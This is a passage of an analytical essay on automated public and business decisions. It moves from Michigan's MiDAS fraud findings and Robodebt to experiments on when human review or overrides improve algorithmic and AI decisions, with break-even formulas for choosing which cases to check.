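where *n* is the number of decisions a week, *e* is the share that are wrong, and *T* is the number of weeks until somebody with the power to change the rule does so. Automation increases *n*. Removing the people who know the case increases *e*, and cutting off complaints increases *T*.

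The number of wrong decisions is the number made each week, times the error rate, times the weeks before the rule is corrected. Suppose an office makes 100 decisions a week, gets 20% wrong and corrects its rule after 10 weeks. It makes 200 wrong decisions. If software makes 1,000 a week, gets 40% wrong and runs for 50 weeks, it makes 20,000, a hundred times as many, although none of the three factors rose more than tenfold.

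Michigan's records give some idea of what the software missed because nobody talked to the claimant. In 15% of the reversals up to May 2017, the agency had reached the claimant and learned something new. In another 7.5%, the information had arrived after the decision and nobody had considered it. Sometimes the agency already had what it needed to reach the claimant. Michelle Davison testified that she never received her questionnaire because she had moved. She phoned the agency in December 2014 about her online account and gave her new address, but the agency didn't send the questionnaire again. A fraud finding followed less than three weeks later. She won a late appeal in 2017.

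Complaints reached the agency, but for a long time they didn't change the rule. Judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings they reviewed, compared with 21% of the agency's other decisions, according to FOX 17's report on the state audit. They reversed, dismissed, changed or sent back the rest. Each ruling dealt with one claimant, while the logic trees kept producing new cases. The queue of appeals had begun to grow before MiDAS started, and it passed 26,000 in April 2015.

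A later opinion in the Cahoo case (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2021) describes what happened inside the agency. Its former director, Stephen Geskey, testified that he had recommended against the rules for finding fraud and that nobody acted on his advice, though it is unclear which of his successors he told. Claimants who called the collections department to dispute a finding had to hang up and dial another number because the agency did not transfer calls between its helplines. The head of collections could not stop a collection and had never heard of the 93% error rate.

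The default rule made the problem harder to see, because people who never saw the questionnaire couldn't object, and the agency counted their silence as proof of fraud. The feature had run for about 22 months when the director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, switched it off after staff told her it was finding fraud too often. The state later reversed some 34,000 of the software's findings from that time, or roughly 1,550 for each month the feature ran.

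Caseworkers also make mistakes, but theirs vary from one caseworker to another, while a faulty rule produces the same mistake in every case that fits it. One advantage is that a single change stops the mistake everywhere, and the agency can then look up everyone whose case the rule decided. Tracing the victims of a few hundred careless officials would be much harder.

### Would more human review have helped?

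The 44% reversal rate is a good reason to doubt that a person in the loop would have been enough. The court in the Cahoo case noted that staff who decided fraud cases used the same logic trees as the software, so an employee who followed them also had to find fraud when a questionnaire went unanswered. In Davison's file, employees' names appear beside almost every step.

CSG, the project's consultant, had advised the agency to have MiDAS recommend decisions and examiners review them, rather than rely on software alone. But examiners would have needed a manager's approval only if they disagreed with the software. CSG also wanted to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the penalty was too harsh. Under those conditions, many examiners would probably have approved whatever the software recommended, which is also a problem for laws that require a human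 decision.

In Australia, the main fault lay higher up, with people who had a great deal of say and chose a rule that recipients had no say in. Schneider, in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, stresses the commission's finding that the scheme was known from its inception to conflict with social security law. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment that approved the new settlement, lists "ministerial incompetence" among the subjects of the case, along with officials' knowledge of the illegality or reckless indifference to it. Clerks who averaged incomes by hand would have raised fewer debts, but those debts would have been just as unlawful.

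The courts have not fully accepted the claimants' account of MiDAS either. In 2023, a federal appeals court ruled for two of the agency's supervisors in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (published by FindLaw). The four remaining claimants had each received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took any money, and the court ruled for the supervisors because no earlier case had clearly established that this was too little. It did not decide whether the notices were adequate. Two of the four, Cole and Kristen Mendyk, had admitted fraud in agreements with the agency during their bankruptcies.

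It is also unclear how much worse MiDAS was than the staff it replaced. Michigan's review began with findings from October 2013, so it has no error rate for earlier decisions. In the year to September 2016, after employees had gone back to making fraud findings themselves, judges still reversed or changed 41% of all the agency decisions that reached them. People are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, and they often bring new facts to the hearing, so the agency's error rate across all its decisions was probably below 41%.

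## When does overruling the machine improve its decisions, and when does it spoil them?

Michigan reversed 44% of the fraud findings in which its staff had taken part, so a person's involvement doesn't guarantee a good decision. When the person and the software agree, the person doesn't change the outcome. Overrides therefore improve decisions only if the person is right more often than the software when they disagree, with each case weighted by how much is at stake.

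### Counting the disagreements

Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 900 right. A reviewer then overrules 100 of the 1,000 decisions. This corrects 40 mistakes but reverses 60 correct ones, so the number of correct decisions falls from 900 to 880.

If a reviewer overrules *k* yes-or-no decisions and is right in a share *p* of them, the number of correct decisions changes by

*kp* − *k*(1 − *p*) = *k*(2*p* − 1)

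When there are only two options, overruling the machine improves its decisions overall only if the person is right in more than 50% of the cases where they overrule it. With more than two options, the person and the machine can both be wrong, and replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't affect accuracy. Suppose a shop manager often changes the scheduling program's choice of who should close the shop. If the manager is right in 30% of those cases and the program would have been right in 20%, the changes help, even though most of the manager's choices are wrong.

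An organisation that counts only the mistakes its reviewers catch can't tell whether they improve its decisions. The reviewer in the example caught 40 of the system's 100 mistakes but also overturned 60 good decisions, which made the results worse overall. A reviewer's overall accuracy can be misleading too. Someone who would get only 700 of the 1,000 decisions right alone can still improve on the system by overruling it rarely and mostly when it is wrong.

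| | Decisions overruled | Reviewer right | Reviewer wrong | Correct decisions in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Reviewer steps in often | 100 | 40 | 60 | 880 |
| Reviewer steps in rarely | 30 | 25 | 5 | 920 |

Some mistakes also do more harm than others. If correcting a mistake is worth *G* and spoiling a good decision costs *L*, yes-or-no overrides are worthwhile when

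*p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*)

If *G* is four times *L*, a reviewer needs to be right only 20% of the time, so the one who was right in 40 cases out of 100 does more good than harm. This might apply to accusations of fraud, where a false accusation can harm the claimant far more than a missed case costs the state. A reviewer who cancels accusations could then do more good than harm even if most of the cancellations were wrong.

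To do this calculation, an organisation has to know whether the person or the software was right, and often it can't. If a manager turns down an applicant the software recommended, nobody sees how that applicant would have done the job. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. They can get around it by comparing managers who often overrule the software with those who seldom do, or by randomly assigning cases to people or to the software.

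### When people made good work worse

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) tested whether people produce better work with help from a better language model. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own professions, such as evaluating a supplier's contract or analysing the results of a statistical test. Each worked alone or with one of 13 models, which Merali assigned at random. Professionals with more than five years' experience graded the work out of 7, and a grade of 5 or more raised the participant's pay from $15 to $30.

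For the tasks that involved only analysis and writing, Merali also collected answers the models produced by themselves, and the graders marked these in the same way.

| Who did the work | Average grade out of 7 |
|---|---|
| People alone | 3.5 |
| Weaker models alone | 3.3 to 3.7 |
| People with weaker models | about 4.3 |
| Strongest models alone | about 5 to 6 |
| People with the strongest models | about 4.3 |

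Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model raised the model's own grade by about half a point, but had no detectable effect on the grades of people who used the model. With a weak model, the person and the model together did better than either alone. With the strongest models, the person's involvement lowered the grade by roughly 0.7 to 1.7 points.

Merali concludes that people can improve a model's work only if it is at most slightly better than their own, and that they drag stronger work down towards their own level. Bad overrides may not fully explain this, because participants didn't have to start from a complete answer by the model. Some may have asked it for help with only part of the task, or stopped once the result seemed good enough. Each year of progress in the models still cut participants' time per task by about 8%.

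The tasks were also short, at 20 to 60 minutes. The models ranged from small early ones to some of the most advanced at the time, and none had access to tools. More importantly, the tasks were self-contained, so participants had little relevant knowledge that the model lacked. A consultant who has worked with a client for months knows which figures the client distrusts and which proposal the board has already rejected, but participants had no chance to use that kind of knowledge. On the other hand, models have become much stronger since then, which makes it harder for a person to improve on their output.

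Managers were getting poor results from overruling software long before they had language models. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test covered technical skills, personality, cognitive skills and fit for the job. According to the trade publication Carrier Management (2015), an algorithm turned the answers into a colour-coded recommendation, with green for high-potential candidates. Managers could still overrule the recommendation.

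An earlier version of *Discretion in Hiring*, which covered 131 locations, found that workers stayed in the job about 15% longer once firms had the hiring test. But among managers with similar applicants, hires were worse for those who overruled the test more often. Hoffman and colleagues infer that bias or mistakes often lead managers to overrule the test, but don't rule out that some managers also knew something useful.

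This comparison is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment, because managers who often overrule the test may run branches that people leave sooner for other reasons. The researchers also judged hires mainly by how long they stayed, and a manager might knowingly choose a better worker who is likely to leave early.

In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a unit that allows comparison across different tasks. But they did worse, by 0.23, than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. An organisation that wanted the best result would therefore often have done better to use only the people or only the AI.

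On tasks that involved deciding something, people and machines together did 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. On tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, they did 0.19 better, although few of the experiments involved such tasks and the true effect could be zero. Merali's participants were mostly writing and analysing, and they still made the strongest models' work worse, so it seems that people can worsen the results on creative tasks too.

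Who was better at the task alone mattered even more. The combination gained 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, and lost 0.54 when the AI was better. In one experiment, people identified birds in pictures correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In another, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. This is probably because people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong.

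### What managers in Peru knew

Ferreira and Cermeño León studied Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where people seem to have done better than an algorithm. The agency decides whether to penalise firms that break environmental rules. A legal analyst draws up the charges, considers the firm's reply and recommends a decision. The agency must drop any case it hasn't finished within nine months, or twelve with an extension. In 2023 it had a large backlog and hired dozens of temporary analysts. It also wanted to know whether the algorithm could assign cases to analysts better than team managers did.

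In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026), the algorithm shuffled the cases within each economic sector at random, divided them as evenly as possible among the analysts and put the most urgent ones first. It then worked out which cases each analyst had time for, using the expected time for a case of that complexity. It did this for 100 different shuffles, and the agency used the assignment under which analysts were expected to finish the most cases by the end of the year. None of these steps took account of how skilled each analyst was.

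The researchers randomly chose 56 analysts to work from the algorithm's lists, while managers assigned cases to the other 39. There were 1,405 cases in all. Of the 56 analysts with the algorithm's lists, 34 saw a suggested completion date for every case. For all the other analysts, the researchers chose at random which cases would show a date. Analysts were free to ignore the dates.

The algorithm lowered the share of cases finished by the end of 2023 by about 5 percentage points, or roughly 42 of the 833 cases on its lists. The researchers had predicted that it would speed up the work. Across both groups, analysts finished about 40% of cases in time. Suggested dates raised that share by about 4 points. Neither change had a detectable effect on the size of fines or on how often firms appealed, although the researchers could observe these only for cases that had progressed far enough.

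The managers seem to have done better because they matched cases to people. When managers assigned the work, a case given to an experienced analyst was about 15 percentage points more likely to be complex than one given to a less experienced colleague. When the algorithm assigned it, the difference was only 3 points. Analysts finished simple cases on time at almost the same rate whether managers or the algorithm assigned them, but they finished complex cases on time about 9.5 percentage points less often when the algorithm did.

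A small invented example shows why matching matters even when everyone has the same number of cases. Say two analysts have to share ten complex and ten simple cases, and these are their chances of finishing a case in time:

| | Complex case | Simple case |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced analyst | 60% | 70% |
| New analyst | 20% | 60% |

If the experienced analyst takes all the complex cases and the new one takes all the simple ones, they can expect to finish 12 cases. If each takes five complex and five simple cases, which looks fairer, they can expect to finish 10.5. The experienced analyst is better at both kinds, but by a much larger margin on the complex ones.

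Managers also had soft information from daily contact, such as who wrote well and who was reliable under time pressure. But they also used analysts' experience, which the agency had on record, and an algorithm that used those records might have matched complex cases to experienced people too. That would have been difficult in practice, because the agency ran the algorithm before it had hired 34 of the analysts. Still, the experiment is better evidence against this algorithm than against algorithms for assigning work in general.

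The main result is also fairly uncertain. Ferreira and Cermeño León estimate that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. Without adjusting for differences between analysts and between cases, they find a gap of 4.3 points, which they can't distinguish from zero. Before the work began, the agency cancelled seven of the managers' 46 lists but only two of the algorithm's 58, though the remaining groups had similar measured characteristics.

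The experiment also made the managers' job easier than usual by leaving them fewer than half of the analysts to consider. They could think harder about each one, which may have made their judgement look better than it normally is. Ferreira and Cermeño León add that the agency was unusually busy and had many temporary staff. They also point out that the experiment tested only a complete replacement of the managers' choice, so it doesn't show what would have happened if managers had been free to change the algorithm's lists.

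The suggested dates come closer to such a mixture, because they gave analysts information but left the decisions to people. They seemed to help mainly when managers had assigned the cases, raising timely completion by 5.3 points for those analysts and by 0.5 points for the others. But the difference between these effects is too uncertain to show that dates work better alongside a manager's judgement. Some of the gain may have come from analysts doing the dated cases before the undated ones.

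### Tax inspectors against a risk score

In Senegal, tax inspectors chose half of a year's audits, and an algorithm that scored taxpayers by risk chose the other half (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025, *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*). The algorithm's audits detected 47% less evasion and were less cost-effective. They did not reduce corruption either, though reducing corruption is a common argument for taking such choices away from officials.

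The researchers attribute the result to the inspectors' expertise, the difficulty of the task and the limits of the data. They estimate that even a machine-learning algorithm, which finds patterns in past cases instead of following a fixed scoring formula, would have raised detected evasion only moderately. *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026) reports that World Bank analysts reran and confirmed the calculations. But an earlier version of *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* put the shortfall at 89%, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

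Audits that the algorithm had chosen were also 17 percentage points less likely to take place. The IGC, an economic research centre, regards this as the main bottleneck. Officials may have skipped them because they could see there was little to find, or because they were reluctant to follow a system that had replaced their own choice. If they were reluctant, the algorithm did poorly partly because of the people who had to act on its choices. An organisation that introduces such an algorithm will have the same problem, so the result still helps in deciding whether to adopt one, but it is weaker evidence of how good the algorithm's choices were.

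### Why people step in at the wrong time

To improve a machine's decisions, people need to know something useful and judge when to act on it. In an interview for *Who's better at making hiring decisions, job tests or managers* (2015), Hoffman said that hiring managers get this judgment wrong partly because people are usually overconfident about how much they can learn. This is Hoffman's interpretation of the findings, and the comparison of managers did not test it directly.

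Even modest overconfidence in a reviewer can make decisions much worse. If a system is right in 90% of yes-or-no decisions, a reviewer is right in 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated, the reviewer alone will be right in 80 of 1,000 cases and the system alone in 180. The reviewer is therefore right in 80 of their 260 disagreements, or 31%.

A reviewer who believed they were right 95% of the time would expect to be right in 68% of their disagreements with the system, so they would overrule it every time, leaving 800 correct decisions instead of 900. If a reviewer's confidence is the same in every case, overruling the system makes sense only if they are more accurate than it is. A less accurate reviewer can still help by stepping in only when they have an unusually good reason, such as a phone call from a claimant whose letter went to the wrong address.

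People can also go wrong by counting the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much two opinions are worth when they rest on different evidence. A disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of the people who have it and wrongly flag 1% of those who don't. One flag by itself means the patient has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. Two flags based on different evidence raise the chance to 83.1%.

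But if the AI's flag is based on exactly the same evidence as the doctor's, it adds no information, so the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who treats it as an independent second opinion will be far too sure of the diagnosis.

Counting the same fact twice can lead to a bad override. A job test may already have marked an applicant down for changing jobs often, and still recommend them because of their other answers. If the manager marks the applicant down again for the job changes, the manager may turn away someone the test was right to recommend. Managers can't easily avoid this if they can't see what went into the recommendation.

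Amin and colleagues work out how large the resulting errors are when someone has to estimate a number. In their model, information has a precision, which is higher when the information is more exact (it is one divided by the variance). Let *b* be the precision of what everyone knows at the start, *h* that of the person's own information, and *a* that of the machine's. Let *s* be the share of the machine's information that the person already has. The average squared error is then

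- 1/(*b* + *h*) for the person alone
- 1/(*b* + *a*) for the machine alone
- 1/*T* + 2*sa*/*T*² for a person who uses the machine's advice and treats all of it as new, where *T* = *b* + *h* + *a*

The term 2*sa*/*T*² is the penalty for overlap. It disappears if the machine uses nothing the person already knows. Suppose *b* = *h* = 1 and the person already has two thirds of the machine's information.

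| Precision of the machine's information, *a* | Error: person alone | Error: machine alone | Error: person using the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | **0.50** | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.53 | **0.49** |
| 1.4 | 0.50 | **0.42** | 0.46 |

The lowest error in each row is in bold. The person does best to ignore the weakest machine, combine their judgment with the middle one's, and leave the decision to the strongest. These results depend on the overlap. If the person already has less than half of the machine's information, even a weak machine's advice helps. If they already have more than three quarters of it, combining the two judgments is never the best choice for these values of *b* and *h*.

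In the model, all the harm comes from how people use the advice. Someone who allowed correctly for the overlap would never do worse with the advice than without it, and would always have something to add to the machine's answer. Amin and colleagues therefore suggest designing machines to predict what people miss, and showing people which parts of the advice are new to them. They also conclude that a sufficiently good machine will always do better without the person, but this assumes people never get better at using the machine.

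Double counting can't fully explain Merali's findings. In the double-counting model, people who use a better machine eventually do better, though they improve more slowly than the machine does. But Merali's participants produced work of the same quality whichever machine they used.

### What separates the good results from the bad

Another experiment with Senegal's tax administration, reported in *Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026), had the opposite result to the one on audits. Sarr worked on both, so the difference is unlikely to come from researchers favouring one side. The experiment tested ways of estimating property values for a new tax register in Dakar, the capital. The researchers randomly divided 94 neighbourhoods, with more than 41,600 properties, into two groups. In one, officials valued each property by their own judgement. In the other, an algorithm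 predicted the value from satellite images and from features that officials had recorded on site. The researchers then tried an algorithm that used only remotely collected data, with no input from officials.

They checked the results against valuations of 2,289 properties by certified assessors, who have more training than the officials and cost more.

| Method | How much closer to the assessors' values than the officials were | Tax rate on the most valuable fifth of properties |
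|---|---|---|
| Officials' judgement | | 1.7% |
| Algorithm with officials' input | 45% | 5.2% |
| Algorithm without officials' input | 56% | 6.6% |

The tax code implies a rate of 8.6% for the most valuable fifth of properties. Officials undervalued expensive properties so much that their owners paid a lower rate than the 3.8% paid by owners of the cheapest ones. Even officials' limited input into the algorithm made it worse, because they recorded some property features wrongly.

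Corruption doesn't seem to be the reason, because officials also undervalued expensive properties in a test using photographs, where they had nothing to gain. They also valued a property 31% lower when the researchers described the owner as retired, although retired people's homes in the area are not worth less. The researchers conclude that the officials didn't know enough about property values, and that more training or experience would not have helped much.

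The researchers used assessors' valuations both to set up the algorithm and to judge it, which could favour the algorithm. But it also did better on properties not used to set it up, and the results held when the researchers set it up again with values from their own surveys.

Knebelmann and colleagues offer an explanation for the difference between the two Senegalese experiments. The property algorithm learned from 4,916 valuations by assessors, so it had many examples of the right answer. The designers of the audit algorithm had no list of who had evaded tax, so they used a formula based on international practice. The audit inspectors were also highly skilled, unlike the officials who valued property.

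The other experiments fit this pattern fairly well.

| | What people knew that the software lacked | What the software had to work with | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short professional tasks (Merali) | Little, as the tasks were self-contained | Everything needed for the task | The strongest models alone |
| Hiring (Hoffman and colleagues) | Perhaps something from meeting applicants | Applicants' test answers | Managers who overruled the test less |
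| Property values (Knebelmann and colleagues) | Little, except about cheap properties | Thousands of expert valuations | The algorithm |
| Assigning cases (Ferreira and Cermeño León) | Which analysts could handle complex cases | Deadlines and expected times, but nothing on skill | Probably the managers |
| Choosing audits (Bachas and colleagues) | Inspectors' expertise | A general risk formula | The inspectors |

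People did better where they knew something important that the software lacked, and where its designers had no good examples of the right answer to give it. Hiring is the least clear case. Managers met the applicants, so they had information the test lacked, yet those who relied more on that information got worse results. They may have had too little feedback to learn how good their judgement was, because they never saw how the people they rejected would have done. By contrast, a team manager in Peru who gave a hard case to the wrong analyst would probably have found out within weeks.

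The answer can also differ within a single task. In Dakar, officials did better than the algorithm only at not overvaluing the cheapest fifth of properties. They came much closer to the algorithm's accuracy when they had met the owner or the property was rented, probably because they could then ask about the rent. If the government particularly wants to avoid overtaxing people with cheap homes, the researchers recommend that officials value that fifth and the algorithm values the rest. The tax office would then need a way to identify the cheap properties before anyone has valued them.

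## Which automated decisions are worth a person's time to check?

An organisation that reviews only some decisions has to choose which to check before it knows which are wrong, so it has to work from an estimate of the risk. Dakar's tax office would have the same problem in picking out the cheap properties.

### The break-even rule

Checking a decision makes sense if the loss it is likely to prevent is greater than the cost of the check. Let *q* be the chance that the automated decision is wrong, *r* the chance that the reviewer corrects it if it is wrong, *L* the loss from an uncorrected error and *k* the cost of a review. A review pays for itself when

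*q* × *r* × *L* > *k*, or *q* > *k*/(*rL*)

Suppose a review costs $5, reviewers correct 60% of the errors they see, and an error costs $500. The break-even risk is 5/(0.6 × 500), or about 1.7%. Checking a decision with a 3% chance of being wrong saves $9 on average, which is more than the review costs, but at a 1% chance it saves only $3. The review cost *k* includes the reviewer's time and any harm from the delay, which grows when cases queue.

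The same rule works for the shop manager who spends a minute checking each shift in the rota. 5% of the shifts are wrong, and the manager fixes 60% of those. If the manager's time costs €30 an hour, each check costs 50 cents, and checking every shift is worthwhile if a wrong one does more than about €17 of harm.

Reviewers also spoil some good decisions, and this matters most when errors are rare, because nearly every decision they see is then correct. If *s* is the chance that a reviewer wrongly changes a correct decision, and this also costs *L*, a review pays when

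*qrL* − (1 − *q*)*sL* > *k*

With the same numbers and an *s* of just 1%, the break-even risk almost doubles, from 1.7% to 3.3%.

The rule is most useful when the risk varies a lot between decisions. Here are 10,000 invented decisions, again with a $5 review, a 60% correction rate, a $500 loss and no spoiled decisions:

| Chance of error | Decisions | Errors corrected if people check them all | Loss prevented | Cost of checking | Net gain |
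|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 200 | 48 | $24,000 | $1,000 | $23,000 |
| 20% | 300 | 36 | $18,000 | $1,500 | $16,500 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 30 | $15,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| 1% | 3,500 | 21 | $10,500 | $17,500 | −$7,000 |
| 0.1% | 5,000 | 3 | $1,500 | $25,000 | −$23,500 |

Checking only the riskiest 1,500 of the 10,000 decisions gains $49,500, while checking all of them gains $19,000. The smaller review corrects 83% of the errors that full review would correct, with 15% of the work. A firm that compared full review only with no review would choose full review and miss the larger gain.

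### Two thresholds

Organisations can apply the rule by setting two thresholds. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) analyses this approach for yes-or-no decisions. For example, software that decides whether two customer records belong to the same person gives each pair a score *p*, its estimate of the chance that they match. The software answers no below the lower threshold and yes above the upper one, and a person decides the pairs in between.

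Using match scores to choose which cases to review works best if the scores are calibrated, so that, for example, 90% of the pairs with a score of 0.9 really do match. For a score of *p*, the software's chance of error is then the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. A reviewer who never made mistakes would prevent, on average, one error in every two cases scored 0.5, but only one in every 20 cases scored 0.95. An organisation with limited staff should therefore start with the scores closest to 0.5 and work outwards, with each further review worth a little less.

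If a review costs $5 and corrects 60% of errors, and each error costs $500, the thresholds are 1.7% and 98.3%. They can be asymmetrical. If wrongly merging two customers' records costs $500 but failing to merge duplicates costs only $50, the lower threshold rises to 16.7% and the upper one stays at 98.3%.

Muric and Minton simulated 10,000 cases whose scores were mostly near 0 or 1, and tried 900 pairs of thresholds. They measured results by F1, a number between 0 and 1 that falls when the software wrongly answers yes or misses a true yes. When people could review at most 20% of the cases, the best F1 was about 0.93. Reviewing more cases kept raising F1, but by less and less. The share of yes answers that were right rose sharply with the first few reviews and then levelled off, while the share of true yeses found improved more gradually.

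Extra review stops being useful sooner when fewer cases have middling scores. Muric and Minton also applied their method to a record-matching system at their own company, where nearly all the scores were close to 0 or 1. They estimated an F1 above 0.985 with people reviewing fewer than 3% of the pairs. They had no correct answers to compare the results with, so they calculated the F1 from the scores themselves, assuming that the scores were calibrated and the reviewers perfect. That makes it closer to a best case than to a measurement.

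An organisation can also have a person check only part of a decision. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, had a language model rate about 3,400 papers submitted to a machine learning conference on ten aspects of quality. They then chose a few aspects on which to add a human reviewer's assessment. In the simpler version of their method, an aspect is worth a person's time if it matters a lot to the final score and the model's rating leaves a lot of doubt about it. With 20–30% of the human information, they predicted the papers' final scores about as well as with all of it. Those final scores also came from human reviewers, so the study can't show whether they were right.

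### When the reviewers are real people

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested selective review on people who do make mistakes. American adults judged whether statements based on Wikipedia pages were true or false. About 65% were true. They could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance of winning $20 that grew with their accuracy. Without internet access, GPT-4o, a leading language model at the time, estimated the chance that each statement was true. The researchers calibrated these estimates against the known answers.

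In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's estimate. They were right 73.5% of the time. They would have been right 73.3% of the time if they had always followed the AI, so on average they seemed to add almost nothing. But the results depended on how certain the AI's estimate was.

| AI's estimate that the statement is true | Correct if people follow the AI | Correct when people decide |
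|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI when its estimate was between 33% and 69%. Outside that range, they would have been right more often if they had copied the AI.

The main reason was that they trusted their own judgement too much. They were wrong about 29% of the statements they rated as definitely false and 16% of those they rated as definitely true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that removing this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while giving the AI's estimate its proper weight would have added only 0.1. Professionals may be different. An earlier study of radiologists, on which Agarwal also worked, found that they gave the AI too little weight but were not overconfident in their own judgement.

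People also put in less effort when the AI's estimate was more certain. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the estimate was 100% than when it was 50%. The researchers estimate that this only modestly reduced the quality of people's own judgement, mostly on statements that the AI rated as probably false.

The value of a review depends heavily on the reviewer. At an estimate of 50%, a perfect reviewer would prevent 0.5 errors per statement, while the participants prevented 0.12. At 81%, a perfect reviewer would prevent 0.19, while the participants slightly increased the number of errors. These participants were therefore worth using only in the middle range, whereas a perfect reviewer whose time was free would be worth using on every statement.

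The researchers used the first stage to design the best way of dividing the work. In September 2024 they tested it against alternatives with new participants, who made 80,000 judgements.

| Who decides | Correct | Average human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | none |
| People without the AI's estimates | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People with the AI's estimates | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
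| AI when it is confident, otherwise people without its estimates | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI when it is confident, otherwise people with its estimates | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

The best policy let the AI decide when its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, and gave people the remaining cases along with the estimate. It was 1.6 points more accurate than full automation. Compared with having people decide every case with the AI's help, it was 2.6 points more accurate and took 55% less human time. Nearly all of the benefit came from choosing who decided each case. Showing people the AI's estimate in the uncertain cases added only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance.

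Where people have to make every decision, perhaps because the law requires it, the AI's help added 3.5 points. A three-level signal, like a traffic light, worked as well as the exact estimates.

Agarwal and colleagues chose the thresholds for accuracy alone, without counting people's time, so even the best policy may not be worth the time it takes. For every 1,000 statements, the policy gave 16 more correct answers than the AI alone and took about five and a half hours of work, or 21 minutes for each extra correct answer. That may be a good use of time if the statement is a health claim that millions of people will read, but probably not if it is a detail on a seldom-visited web page. An organisation that took people's time into account would give them a narrower range of cases.

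As AI improves, the gain from review falls faster than the number of cases to review. In the August 2026 version of the paper, the researchers repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, using a sample of 5,000 statements.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| Correct: people decide everything with its estimates | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Statements that the best policy gives to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |
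| Gain of the best policy over AI alone | 2.3 points | 0.4 points |

The best policy still sends almost one in seven statements to people, but most of these are near the edge of the range, where people are hardly better than the AI. A $5 review would pay for itself on average if a wrong answer cost more than about $100 with GPT-4o, or more than about $170 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Having people decide every statement with the newer model's help would lower accuracy by 3.4 points.

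These figures are predictions, because the researchers combined the new model's estimates with the behaviour of people they tested in 2024. People might pay more attention to a model they know is better. GPT-5.6 Sol is probably also more accurate than the table suggests, because 12 of the 20 apparent mistakes the researchers checked came from a wrong or ambiguous answer in the database.

### One reader or two for a mammogram

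In European breast cancer screening, two radiologists usually read every mammogram. The second reading finds a few cancers that the first one misses, 0.44 per 1,000 women according to an earlier analysis that combined several studies. That is one extra cancer for every 2,300 or so second readings, or about 45 hours of work if a radiologist reads 50 mammograms an hour. Radiologists are also in short supply.

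A Swedish trial called MASAI, reported by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, tested whether software could pick out the mammograms that need a second reader. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 and above the software also marked suspicious areas. The software never cleared a woman or called her back by itself.

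The results for about the first 40,000 women in the AI group show how unevenly the cancers were distributed. The last column again assumes 50 readings an hour and counts both readings for a score of 10.

| Risk score | Women | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer found | Reading time per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 | about 100 hours |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 | about 4 hours |
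| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 | about 33 minutes |

Only 7% of the women had a score of 10, but they had 85% of the cancers found. So a second reading is far more likely to matter for them than for women with a score of 3.

The whole trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this procedure or to the usual two readers. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the workload and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results and adds the interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening.

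| | One or two readers, with AI | Two readers, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no change in the number of false alarms. At 50 readings an hour, the reduction would save about 970 hours.

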